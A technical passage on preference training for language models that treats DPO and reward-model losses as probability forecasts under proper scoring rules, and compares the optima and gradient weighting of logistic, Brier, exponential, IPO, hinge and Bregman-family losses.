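# Does the choice of scoring rule change what a preference-trained model learns?

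## Preference training as probability forecasting

Preference training adjusts a language model towards the responses that people favour. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after fine-tuning on example responses. The training data are preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the one a rater preferred. The rater may be a person or another AI model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good response.

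Because raters disagree and some pairs of responses are close, each pair has a preference probability, p, the chance that a rater prefers the first response to the second. A model trained on preference pairs estimates p, and the training loss penalises the estimate once the label is known. Weather forecasts are scored the same way. A forecaster states a probability of rain, the day turns out wet or dry, and a formula converts the forecast and the outcome into a penalty. Statisticians call such a formula a scoring rule and have studied scoring rules since 1950. The standard methods of preference training all use the logarithmic scoring rule, though many others would serve the same formal purpose.

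### Reward models

To turn comparisons into a training signal, developers need an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets it out in two moves. Each response i has a hidden positive strength s(i), and a rater prefers i to j with probability s(i)/(s(i) + s(j)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r then gives

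P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)).

The function σ is the logistic link function, which converts a difference in rewards into a preference probability. If two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of 0.85 gives the higher-reward response a probability of 0.7, and a lead of 2.2 gives it 0.9. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. The model leaves out many sources of variation in preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls it "deliberately minimal" and attributes its usefulness to the simple loss it yields.

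A reward model is a network that gives each response such a score. Developers typically take a language model, add a small linear layer that outputs a single number, and train it by logistic regression on reward differences. For each preference pair, they compute the margin v, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, and minimise −log σ(v) averaged over the data. Because σ(v) is the probability the reward model assigns to the rater's actual choice, minimising this loss makes the observed labels as probable as possible.

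### DPO in three steps

In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the rater. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty limits the shift. If π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives to response y on prompt x, and π_ref is the reference model from which training starts, the objective is to maximise

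E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, targets the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues first solve the objective exactly. Some algebra turns it into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where

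π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π\*. The best model is thus the reference model reweighted by reward. The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

The second step solves the same formula for the reward:

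r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

A reward is now a log ratio between two language models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that this form loses no generality under mild assumptions. For any reward function, some language model reproduces it up to a constant for each prompt, and these constants affect neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal model.

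In the third step the new expression goes into the reward-model loss. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, both responses answer the same prompt, and so the intractable β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is −log σ(v) with

v = β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. Developers can minimise this directly by adjusting π. The loss has the same form as for a reward model; only the computation of the margin differs.

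β determines how far the model must move from the reference model to make a given forecast. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so every margin is zero and the implied forecast for every pair is 0.5. To reach a forecast of 0.7, the margin must rise to 0.85. With β = 0.1, this requires the odds of the preferred response over the other to grow by a factor of about 4,800 relative to the reference model. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 5.4. Two language models can therefore make identical forecasts about raters while behaving very differently, and researchers who change β along with the loss may mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

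*TLRS-DPO* (2026), a proposal for scoring individual tokens by risk, still describes DPO as the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. However, the logarithm in DPO's loss enters only at the third step, and the first two steps would be the same with another scoring rule. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation, tracing DPO to two independent bodies of theory, a model of human choice (Bradley–Terry) and the theory of proper scoring rules. They argue that developers can vary either one without being bound by the other.

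### Scoring rules and strict propriety

A scoring rule assigns a loss to a stated probability q once the outcome is known. If the true probability of the event is p, the forecaster's expected loss is p times the loss when the event happens plus (1 − p) times the loss when it does not. The rule is strictly proper if the forecaster minimizes this expected loss only by stating the true probability, q = p.

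Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose the loss is 1 − q when the event happens and q when it does not. If p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4q, so the forecaster minimises it by reporting q = 1. In preference training, this rule would maximise the average probability of the observed labels, which, as Lambert warns, is not the same as maximising their average log-probability. A rule that counts only whether the forecast was on the right side of one half is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected loss.

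Three strictly proper rules recur in the literature. They are, with the loss when the event happens first and the loss when it does not second:

| Rule | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −log q | −log(1 − q) |
| Brier score | (1 − q)² | q² |
| Spherical score | −q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | −(1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) |

The Brier score came first, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier was writing for the US Weather Bureau, where people worried that forecasters might "hedge", choosing forecasts to suit the scoring system instead of reporting what they expected. In his example, it rains on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by stating 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42, compared with 0.44 for stating 0.2 every time. (Brier summed over both the rain and no-rain categories,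 so his figures are twice those from the formula above.) The log score goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) recounts that John McCarthy first stated propriety clearly in 1956 and that the spherical score came from psychology in the 1960s. L. J. Savage made proper scoring rules a foundation for subjective probability in 1971.

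Preference training uses the log score because it adopted maximum likelihood, the most common method of fitting a statistical model, which is equivalent to minimising the log score. The model assigns probability σ(v) to the rater's actual choice, where v is the margin, so the log score is −log σ(v). Keeping the logistic link but changing the scoring rule gives other losses on the same margin, such as (1 − σ(v))² for the Brier score. A scoring rule combined with a link in this way is called a composite loss.

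### One forecast under different rules

If 70 per cent of raters prefer the first response in a pair, a model that predicts 0.7 has an expected log score of 0.611 (with natural logarithms) and an expected Brier score of 0.210. Neither is zero, because raters disagree and no single forecast can match them all. If the model predicts 0.9 instead, the expected log score rises to 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765, and the expected Brier score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.250. Both rules therefore penalise 0.9 more than 0.7, the true proportion. For several forecasts, the next table gives the excess, which is the expected loss minus that of predicting 0.7, and adds the spherical score.

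| Stated probability | Excess, log | Excess, Brier | Excess, spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| 0.99 | 0.778 | 0.084 | 0.059 |

The columns have different units, so values can be compared only within a column. The Brier score penalizes forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 equally because both are 0.2 away from the true probability of 0.7. The log score penalizes 0.9 nearly twice as much as 0.5, whereas the spherical score penalizes 0.5 more. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the log excess by five and the Brier excess by two. As the stated probability approaches 1, the log excess grows without limit, while the Brier excess never passes 0.09. Forecasters have long disagreed about the severity of the log score.

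Savage's representation accounts for this pattern: every strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex curve, and every such curve that is bounded produces a strictly proper rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives a rigorous version, and the published paper (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) became the standard reference. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise; here the signs are reversed so that scores are losses. For a yes-or-no event, let G(p) be minus the expected loss of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. For the Brier score G(p) = −p(1 − p), and for the log score G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Both curves are lowest at p = 1/2, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

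Stating q amounts to picking the straight line that touches the curve at q. The expected loss is then minus the height of that line at the true probability p. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so the line is highest at p when it touches the curve there, which is to say when q = p. For any other forecast the excess loss is the vertical gap between curve and line:

G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

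Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is (p − q)², and for the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the stated probabilities. Under any strictly proper score, the gap is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one, but how fast it widens as the two move apart depends on how sharply the curve bends.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence appears in DPO both as the penalty that keeps the language model close to the reference model and as the excess loss from a wrong preference forecast. Replacing the log score with the Brier score in the third step of the derivation changes only the excess loss.

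### Where identical optima might not be enough

Suppose two developers train the same network on the same preference pairs, with the same link and the same β, but one uses the log score and the other uses the Brier score. If they have unlimited data and the network can represent every preference probability, both losses are minimised at the true probabilities, so they have the same population minimiser. Gneiting and Raftery give the corresponding result for parameter estimation. Under suitable conditions, fitting a correct model with any strictly proper rule converges on the true parameters as the sample grows. In this idealised case, the choice of rule should not affect what the model learns.

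Changing the scoring rule may affect what a model learns mainly by changing the scale of the loss. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) gives a general form of the loss that covers Bradley–Terry reward models, DPO and several relatives: a regularisation term plus a sum over comparisons of some function of the score difference. Multiplying that function by a constant doesn't move its minimum, but it changes the function's weight relative to the regularisation term and the size of each training step. Replacing the log score with the Brier score without adjusting other settings has a similar effect, because the two rules have different scales. Settings can matter a good deal even when the loss stays the same. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that DPO appeared in May 2023 and that people took until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made it work.

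The choice of scoring rule may matter more when the idealised conditions fail. The number of labels is finite, and each pair often has only one. That label records a preference of 0 or 1 whatever the true probability, and a large network may be able to fit it exactly. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules with a common optimum regularise differently in finite samples.

The model may also be misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true probabilities. A reward model assigns one number to each response, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that two assumptions behind Bradley–Terry fail in practice: that preferences depend only on reward differences, and that they are transitive. A misspecified model will learn some wrong set of probabilities however much data it is trained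 on, and the scoring rule can affect which set it learns. In the example above, a model that could output only 0.5 or 0.9 would do better with 0.5 under the log score and with 0.9 under the spherical score.

Optimisation also usually stops before reaching a minimum. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train a reward model for a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. The resulting model depends on the updates made during training as well as on where the minimum lies, and the loss determines those updates.

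Finally, some labels are wrong because raters misread, hurry or misunderstand the instructions. Strictly proper rules then reward accurate forecasts of the recorded labels, including the errors. If errors reverse one label in ten at random, a true preference probability of 0.7 becomes 0.66 in the recorded labels, and with unlimited data every strictly proper rule leads the model to 0.66.

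## Which preference losses share the same optimum

Strictly proper scoring rules have the same population minimiser only when they use the same link. But researchers usually write a preference loss as a function of the margin, without naming a scoring rule or a link, and several of the best-known losses have different minimisers. Replacing one of these losses with another therefore changes what the model would learn from unlimited data.

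### Recovering the link from a margin loss

Take one preference pair, and let v be the model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. The margin is then v if the rater prefers the first response and −v if the rater prefers the second. Writing φ for the loss as a function of the margin, the expected loss is

p φ(v) + (1 − p) φ(−v).

For a smooth loss the minimum lies where the derivative is zero, so that p φ′(v) = (1 − p) φ′(−v). Solving for p gives

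p = φ′(−v) / (φ′(−v) + φ′(v)).

The right-hand side converts a margin into a probability, so it is a link function. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) proves that it is the only link under which φ is a proper composite loss, apart from some ambiguity where φ has flat stretches. (Reid and Williamson use "link" for the inverse function, which converts probabilities into margins.) Converting a fully trained model's margins with a different link gives the wrong probabilities.

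DPO's loss, φ(v) = log(1 + e^(−v)), is a convenient check on the formula. Its derivative is −σ(−v), so the formula gives σ(v)/(σ(v) + σ(−v)). The denominator equals one, which leaves σ(v), the logistic link. The population minimiser is therefore the margin at which σ(v) = p, which is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). If 80 per cent of raters prefer the first response, this margin is log 4, or about 1.39.

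### Six losses from classification

Predicting which of two responses a rater will prefer is a binary classification problem, and statisticians have many losses for such problems. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies six of them to DPO's margin. The logistic loss corresponds to DPO, the squared loss to IPO (identity preference optimization), and the hinge loss to SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) without the supervised term in its original version. The other three had no counterpart in preference training at the time. Of these, the exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers, and the Savage loss comes from later work on making such algorithms robust to outliers.

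The table gives the population minimiser of each loss for a single pair with p above one half, first as a formula and then for three values of p.

| Loss | φ(v) | Method | Optimal margin | p = 0.55 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−v)) | DPO | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.20 | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^v)² | – | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.20 | 1.39 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | – | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
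| Squared | (v − 1)² | IPO | 2p − 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − v)² | – | 2p − 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − v) | SLiC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since 1/(1 + e^v) equals 1 − σ(v), the Savage loss is (1 − σ(v))², which is the Brier score with a logistic link. Its derivative is −2σ(v)(1 − σ(v))², and substituting this into the link formula gives σ(v) again. The Savage loss therefore has the same minimiser as DPO's loss for every p, although Savage uses the Brier score and DPO uses the log score.

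The Savage loss is not convex, although Tang and colleagues describe all six losses as convex. It stays between 0 and 1, and it is concave wherever the model gives the rater's choice a probability below one third. This does no harm for a single pair, because Reid and Williamson prove that the expected value of any proper composite loss with an increasing, differentiable link has only one turning point as the margin varies. But developers minimise the sum over many pairs, which may have several local minima.

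For the **exponential loss**, φ′(v) = −e^(−v), and the link formula gives e^v/(e^v + e^(−v)), which is σ(2v). The optimal margin is therefore half the log-odds. Since DPO's margin is proportional to β, training with the exponential loss at β has the same optimum as DPO at 2β. For example, the exponential loss at β = 0.05 matches DPO at β = 0.1.

For the squared loss, the formula gives the linear link q = (1 + v)/2. Then (v − 1)² = 4(1 − q)², so IPO's loss is four times the Brier score with this link. IPO and the Savage loss therefore share a scoring rule but have different optima. For margins below −1 or above 1, the linear link returns values below zero or above one, which are not valid probabilities. The truncated quadratic loss has the same minimiser as the squared loss for any p strictly between 0 and 1, but it is zero for margins above 1.

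At p = 0.8, the expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.6v for margins v between −1 and 1, so it falls until v = 1. It then rises, because only the 20 per cent of raters who disagree still add to the loss. The minimum is at v = 1 for every p between one half and one. A pair that divides raters 51 to 49 therefore has the same optimal margin as one that divides them 99 to 1, and the fitted margin shows only which response most raters prefer.

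Reid and Williamson reach the same conclusion by smoothing the hinge loss's corner, computing the link, and then letting the smoothed loss approach the original. In the limit, the link maps every margin between −1 and 1 to a probability of one half. They also prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when minimising it puts the forecast on the correct side of every threshold between 0 and 1. Minimising the hinge loss guarantees this only for the threshold of one half.

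Tang and colleagues show that minimising a smooth convex loss that slopes downwards at v = 0 gives a margin of the correct sign for every pair, provided the model can score pairs freely. They add that the predictions "can differ drastically" from one loss to another.

### From the margin to the language model

Tang and colleagues' theorem on the "equivalence of optimal solutions" shows that RLHF and DPO lead to the same language model when both use the same loss φ. Any difference between the rewards that two losses select therefore carries over to the language models, so the theorem does not imply that all six losses lead to the same model.

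The differences can be large. If p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The exponential loss multiplies them by 1,024, IPO by about 400 and the hinge loss by about 22,000. These figures are for one pair in isolation, but they show why comparing the losses at a single β is uninformative.

Adjusting β makes the exponential loss match DPO exactly, but no adjustment makes IPO match DPO at every p. Lowering IPO's β to 0.043 would make the two agree at p = 0.8, but IPO's log-odds change would then be about 15 per cent larger than DPO's at p = 0.55 and only about half as large at p = 0.99. The smooth losses nearly agree for close pairs once β is adjusted, because 2p − 1 is approximately half the log-odds when p is near one half. Tang and colleagues find the same relation by expanding each loss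 around a margin of zero, where every smooth loss in their table resembles the squared loss with some multiple of β.

A second difference appears when several pairs share responses. Reward models and DPO give each response its own score, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is true, and A beats B and B beats C 80 per cent of the time each. Then A beats C 94 per cent of the time. The log-odds for the three pairs are 1.39, 1.39 and 2.77. The first two sum to the third, apart from rounding, so DPO can fit all three.

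The squared loss has target margins of 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C. No set of rewards can meet all three, because the first two margins sum to 1.20. If the three pairs are equally common, the best compromise has margins of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.99, which all miss their targets even with unlimited data and a network of any size. Tang and colleagues give the general solution for the squared loss, in which each response's optimal reward is its average probability of beating the other responses in the dataset, up to a constant. (With the loss written as (v − 1)², it is twice that average.) This reward exists whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, but it depends on which other responses are in the dataset. If Bradley–Terry holds, the logistic loss recovers the true rewards, up to a constant, whatever the mix of responses.

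### A family that keeps DPO's optimum

It is also possible to start from DPO's optimum and look for all the losses that lead there. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, do this with a method they call Bregman preference optimization, or BPO. They first rewrite the optimum without rewards or the intractable Z(x). If p is the probability that a rater prefers y_w to y_l, the optimal model π\* satisfies

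π\*(y_w|x)/π\*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

These ratios determine π\*, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one. Training therefore only has to match the ratios. Let R_data = (1 − p)/p be the true odds against the preferred response, and let R = e^(−v) be the odds implied by the model's margin. The model is optimal when R = R_data for every pair.

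To measure the mismatch, Kim and colleagues use a Bregman divergence, as in Savage's representation, but draw the convex curve over odds instead of probabilities. For any strictly convex, twice continuously differentiable function h, the mismatch is

h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R).

Nobody can compute this for a single pair, since R_data is unknown. It becomes computable on average. The term h′(R) R_data, averaged over cases in which y_w beats y_l, equals h′(R) averaged over cases in which y_l beats y_w, because R_data is the ratio of the two frequencies. Swapping the names of the two responses turns those cases back into ordinary training data and turns R into 1/R. After dropping a constant, the loss for each labelled pair is

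h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

Different choices of h give different losses. Two of the main ones, KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) and LSIF (least-squares importance fitting), come from older work on estimating the ratio of two probability densities. Kim and colleagues propose SBA, a scaled form of Basu's power divergence with an adjustable exponent λ and a scaling constant s.

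| Instance | h(R) | Loss as a function of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)] | log(1 + e^(−v)) |
| KLIEP | R log R − R | e^(−v) − v |
| LSIF | (R − 1)² | e^(−2v) − 2e^v |
| SBA | (R^(1+λ) − R)/(sλ(λ + 1)) | e^(−(λ+1)v)/(s(λ + 1)) − e^(λv)/(sλ) |

Kim and colleagues prove that every loss in the family has the same optimum as DPO if the model has enough capacity. A Bregman divergence is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so a model that minimises the loss must match every ratio, and the ratios determine the model. The proof assumes that every response and every preference outcome has nonzero probability.

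The link formula gives an independent check. Differentiating the loss gives φ′(−v) = e^v φ′(v) for any h. Substituting this into the formula gives e^v/(1 + e^v), which is σ(v). The Bregman family therefore contains different scoring rules with the same logistic link. For example, at p = 0.8, the expected KLIEP loss has a slope of −0.8e^(−v) − 0.8 + 0.2e^v + 0.2, which is zero when e^v = 4. This gives v ≈ 1.39, the same margin as DPO.

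Two losses from the earlier table also belong to the family. Setting h(R) = 1/(2(1 + R)) gives the Savage loss minus one half. SBA with λ = −½ and s = 4 gives e^(−v/2), which is the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, with β halved. Kim and colleagues used λ = −½ for their summarisation experiments and their larger models, so they tested the exponential loss there with a different β and some clipping and blending.

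"Sufficient capacity" depends on the raters' preferences as well as the size of the network. If those preferences are cyclic, no language model, however large, can match every ratio. The theorem therefore also requires the Bradley–Terry model to hold. When it doesn't, different losses in the family can have different optima.

Other fields also have a choice of scoring rule. Noise-contrastive estimation fits a statistical model by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial samples, usually with the logistic loss. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) reviews generalisations that use other scoring rules and still converge on the true parameters.

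Kim and colleagues contrast BPO with two other generalisations of DPO that have similar names. The first, f-DPO, keeps the log score but replaces the Kullback–Leibler penalty with another divergence. This changes the formula for the best language model, so the optimum moves. The second, f-PO, uses another divergence to measure the distance from the language model to DPO's optimum. Its full form keeps the optimum but needs a trained reward model and estimates of Z(x). A version for preference pairs takes less computation and applies a function directly to σ(v), which can shift the optimum. With the Jeffreys divergence, the loss is (σ(v) − 1) log σ(v), and for p = 0.8 its minimum is at σ(v) = 0.69, a margin of 0.78.

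### Can any loss be joined to any choice model?

Zhou and colleagues prove a result that looks surprising at first if each margin loss has only one link. For any strictly increasing function ψ and any strictly increasing function F that converts real numbers into probabilities, there is a strictly proper scoring rule for which ψ is the loss on one of the two outcomes. In preference training, ψ acts on the negative of the margin, so the loss must keep falling as the margin grows. F is the model of human choice, such as Bradley–Terry. Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers can combine any such loss with any such choice model, and that the loss need not be convex.

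The proof constructs the scoring rule. Let q be the forecast that the first response wins, L₁(q) the charge if it does and L₀(q) the charge if it does not. Properness requires the expected charge to be flat at the truth, which means that

q L₁′(q) + (1 − q) L₀′(q) = 0 for every q.

Once a developer has chosen L₁, which can be any strictly decreasing function, this equation determines L₀ up to a constant. Changing the link changes how L₁ depends on q, and the equation then gives a new L₀ to match.

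For example, the exponential loss is e^(−v) when the first response wins, which equals (1 − q)/q under the logistic link. Solving the equation for the loss when the second response wins gives L₀ = log(q/(1 − q)), which is v. Together, these two losses form a strictly proper scoring rule with the logistic link. At p = 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at the correct margin, 1.39.

Ordinary preference training does not use that rule. The order of the two responses is arbitrary, so developers apply the same function to the winner's margin in either case, and the exponential loss is e^v when the second response wins. With the loss fixed for both outcomes, the only suitable link is σ(2v). Averaging the constructed rule over both orders would instead give the KLIEP loss, e^(−v) − v, up to a factor of two.

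Zhou and colleagues' theorem is therefore correct, but it concerns only half of a scoring rule. It does not make the exponential loss, as used in training, consistent with Bradley–Terry at the same β. If 80 per cent of raters prefer the first response, a model trained to the optimum with the exponential loss has a margin v of 0.69. The logistic link σ(v) converts this margin to a forecast of about 0.67, whereas σ(2v) gives the correct 0.8. Calling a margin loss proper therefore makes sense only if the link is specified.

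The theorem does not cover IPO's loss. The function (v − 1)² decreases until the margin reaches 1 and then increases, so beyond that point the loss grows as the model favours the rater's choice more strongly. Under a proper scoring rule, raising the probability of the observed outcome never increases the loss, so no increasing link can turn IPO's loss into a proper scoring rule over the whole range of margins. Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO, wanted this feature because it stops margins from growing without limit on pairs with only one label. In their own framework, Zhou and colleagues pair IPO with a clipped squared loss that is zero once the forecast reaches one.

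### What published comparisons hold fixed

The next table separates each loss into its scoring rule and link function. The second column gives the penalty when an event forecast with probability q happens.

| Loss | Scoring rule | Link | Same optimum as DPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −log q | σ(v) | Yes |
| Savage | (1 − q)² | σ(v) | Yes |
| KLIEP | (1 − q)/q + log((1 − q)/q) | σ(v) | Yes |
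| LSIF | ((1 − q)/q)² − 2q/(1 − q) | σ(v) | Yes |
| SBA, λ = −½, s = 4 | √((1 − q)/q) | σ(v) | Yes |
| Exponential | √((1 − q)/q) | σ(2v) | Only with β halved |
| Squared (IPO) | 4(1 − q)² | (1 + v)/2, for v from −1 to 1 | No; the target is 2p − 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 4(1 − q)² | (1 + v)/2, for v from −1 to 1 | No; the target is 2p − 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | None that is strictly proper | None | No; only the sign agrees |

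Comparing two rows marked "yes" at the same β isolates the scoring rule. Kim and colleagues came close to this in their dialogue experiment, where they trained models with DPO and several BPO losses, using the same starting model, β, learning rate and batch size. However, they clipped R at 0.01 for the BPO losses. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a margin above 4.6, but it affects the optimum only for pairs with p above 0.99.

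Many other comparisons change more than the scoring rule. Kim and colleagues' main benchmark table compares DPO with SLiC, IPO and other methods that have different targets. Tang and colleagues compare their six losses, which have four different targets at any given β, although they vary β for each loss. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues compare the exponential loss with versions that level off at a ceiling *a* when the model strongly contradicts the label. With *a* = 3, the lowest ceiling they tried, the link formula gives no finite optimal margin for a pair with p above 0.69.

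Even with the same margin formula, two losses can have different optima. SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over the length of each response and subtracts a constant γ from the margin before applying the logistic loss. With γ = 1 and p = 0.8, the optimal margin before subtraction is 2.15 instead of 1.39. For the loss e^(−v/2), subtracting γ only multiplies the loss by a constant, so the optimum stays at 1.39. Kim and colleagues also apply BPO to SimPO's margin, but their optimality theorem does not hold there, because R no longer becomes 1/R when the two responses are swapped. Replacing SimPO's logistic loss with another member of the Bregman family therefore also changes the optimum.

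## How each loss weights easy, hard and contradicted comparisons

Two losses can have the same optimum and still train a model differently, because training proceeds in small steps and the loss sets how much each preference pair contributes to a step. Gradient descent changes the model's parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss. For a single pair with margin v, the chain rule splits that slope into two factors:

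slope of the loss = φ′(v) × slope of the margin.

The slope of the margin depends on the model and the two responses, and is the same under every loss. The loss affects the gradient only through φ′(v), so the size of φ′(v) acts as a weight on the pair.

Kim and colleagues prove that a gradient step on one pair raises that pair's margin under every loss in their Bregman family, all of which share DPO's optimum. Switching losses within the family changes only the length of that step. A step on a batch is a weighted sum over its pairs, and switching losses changes the weights, so it can also change the step's direction.

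### Three pairs under five losses

Differentiating a loss gives its weight. For DPO's logistic loss this is 1 − σ(v), the probability the model assigns to the response the rater rejected. For SBA, Kim and colleagues' adjustable loss, it is (e^(−(λ+1)v) + e^(λv))/s. (They state the gradient in R = e^(−v), and multiplying by R converts it to a gradient in v.)

The table gives these weights for three pairs. At v = −5, the logistic link gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.7 per cent, so the label contradicts the model's prediction. The probability is 50 per cent at v = 0 and 95 per cent at v = 3. A developer can offset a constant factor in the weights by changing the learning rate, so the last column shows each pair's share of the total weight in a batch of only these three.

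| Loss | Weight | v = −5 | v = 0 | v = 3 | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1 − σ(v) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 64, 32, 3 |
| Brier, logistic link | 2σ(v)(1 − σ(v))² | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 5, 93, 2 |
| Exponential | e^(−v) | 148 | 1 | 0.05 | 99, 1, under 1 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5, s = 4 | e^(−v/2)/2 | 6.1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 91, 7, 2 |
| SBA, λ = 0.5, s = 4 | (e^(−1.5v) + e^(0.5v))/4 | 452 | 0.50 | 1.12 | over 99, under 1, under 1 |

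At the same β, every loss except the exponential has the same optimum as DPO. SBA with λ = −0.5 is the exponential loss with β halved, so it is a fairer comparison with DPO than the exponential loss at the original β.

Under DPO, the contradicted pair has twice the weight of the undecided one. Under the Brier score, it has about one nineteenth of the undecided pair's weight, so the label has almost no effect on the model. The Brier weight peaks at v = −0.69, where the model gives the rater's choice a probability of one third, and falls towards zero on both sides. The low weight on strongly contradicted pairs is useful if the label is wrong, but it slows the model's recovery if the model is wrong. As a rough guide, if each margin moves independently at a speed proportional to its weight, and the learning rates are set so that the speeds match at v = 0, a margin takes about seven times as long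 to rise from −5 to 0 with the Brier score as with DPO's log score.

SBA with λ = 0.5 has the opposite pattern, with its lowest weight at v = 0.55 and higher weights in both directions. A pair the model already gets right at v = 3 has more than twice the weight of an undecided pair, whereas under DPO it has about a tenth of an undecided pair's weight. The SBA loss also falls without limit as the margin grows, so only contrary labels, clipping or the end of training will stop it from pushing the margin higher. Kim and colleagues found that raising λ spread the trained model's margins more widely, and that λ = −0.5 gave results close to DPO's.

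They chose s = 4 so that SBA's weight would equal DPO's at v = 0, where every pair starts. Their other losses lack this adjustment, so KLIEP starts with a weight of 2 and LSIF with 4, four and eight times DPO's. Unless the optimiser rescales gradients, training with these losses at DPO's learning rate takes much larger steps from the start. A comparison at one learning rate may then reflect differences in step size as much as differences in the scoring rule.

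For every scoring rule with a logistic link, the weight at a margin of −v is e^v times the weight at a margin of v. When the model prefers one response by a margin of 3, a label that contradicts this preference therefore counts about 20 times as much as one that confirms it, under the log score, the Brier score and SBA alike.

The scoring rule can only multiply both weights by the same factor. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) shows that the derivative of any consistent margin loss is the maximum-likelihood derivative multiplied by an even function, which has the same value at v and −v. For the log score this factor is 1 everywhere. For the Brier score it is 0.5 at v = 0 and 0.09 at v = ±3, while for SBA with λ = 0.5 it is 1 at v = 0 and about 24 at v = ±3. The choice of scoring rule therefore determines how much lopsided forecasts count compared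 with close ones, whether or not the label agrees with the forecast.

### Scoring rules as mixtures of decisions

The common factor can be interpreted using yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a developer must decide whether to replace response B with response A. The loss is c for replacing B when raters would prefer B, and 1 − c for keeping B when they would prefer A. The developer should replace B if the probability that a rater prefers A exceeds c. A forecast q leads to the wrong decision only when the threshold c lies between q and the true probability p.

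Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of such decision costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Smooth rules had a similar representation from 1966. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use this result to compare losses by their weight functions, ω(c). If the forecast q is above p, its excess loss is

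∫ (c − p) ω(c) dc, taken over thresholds c from p to q.

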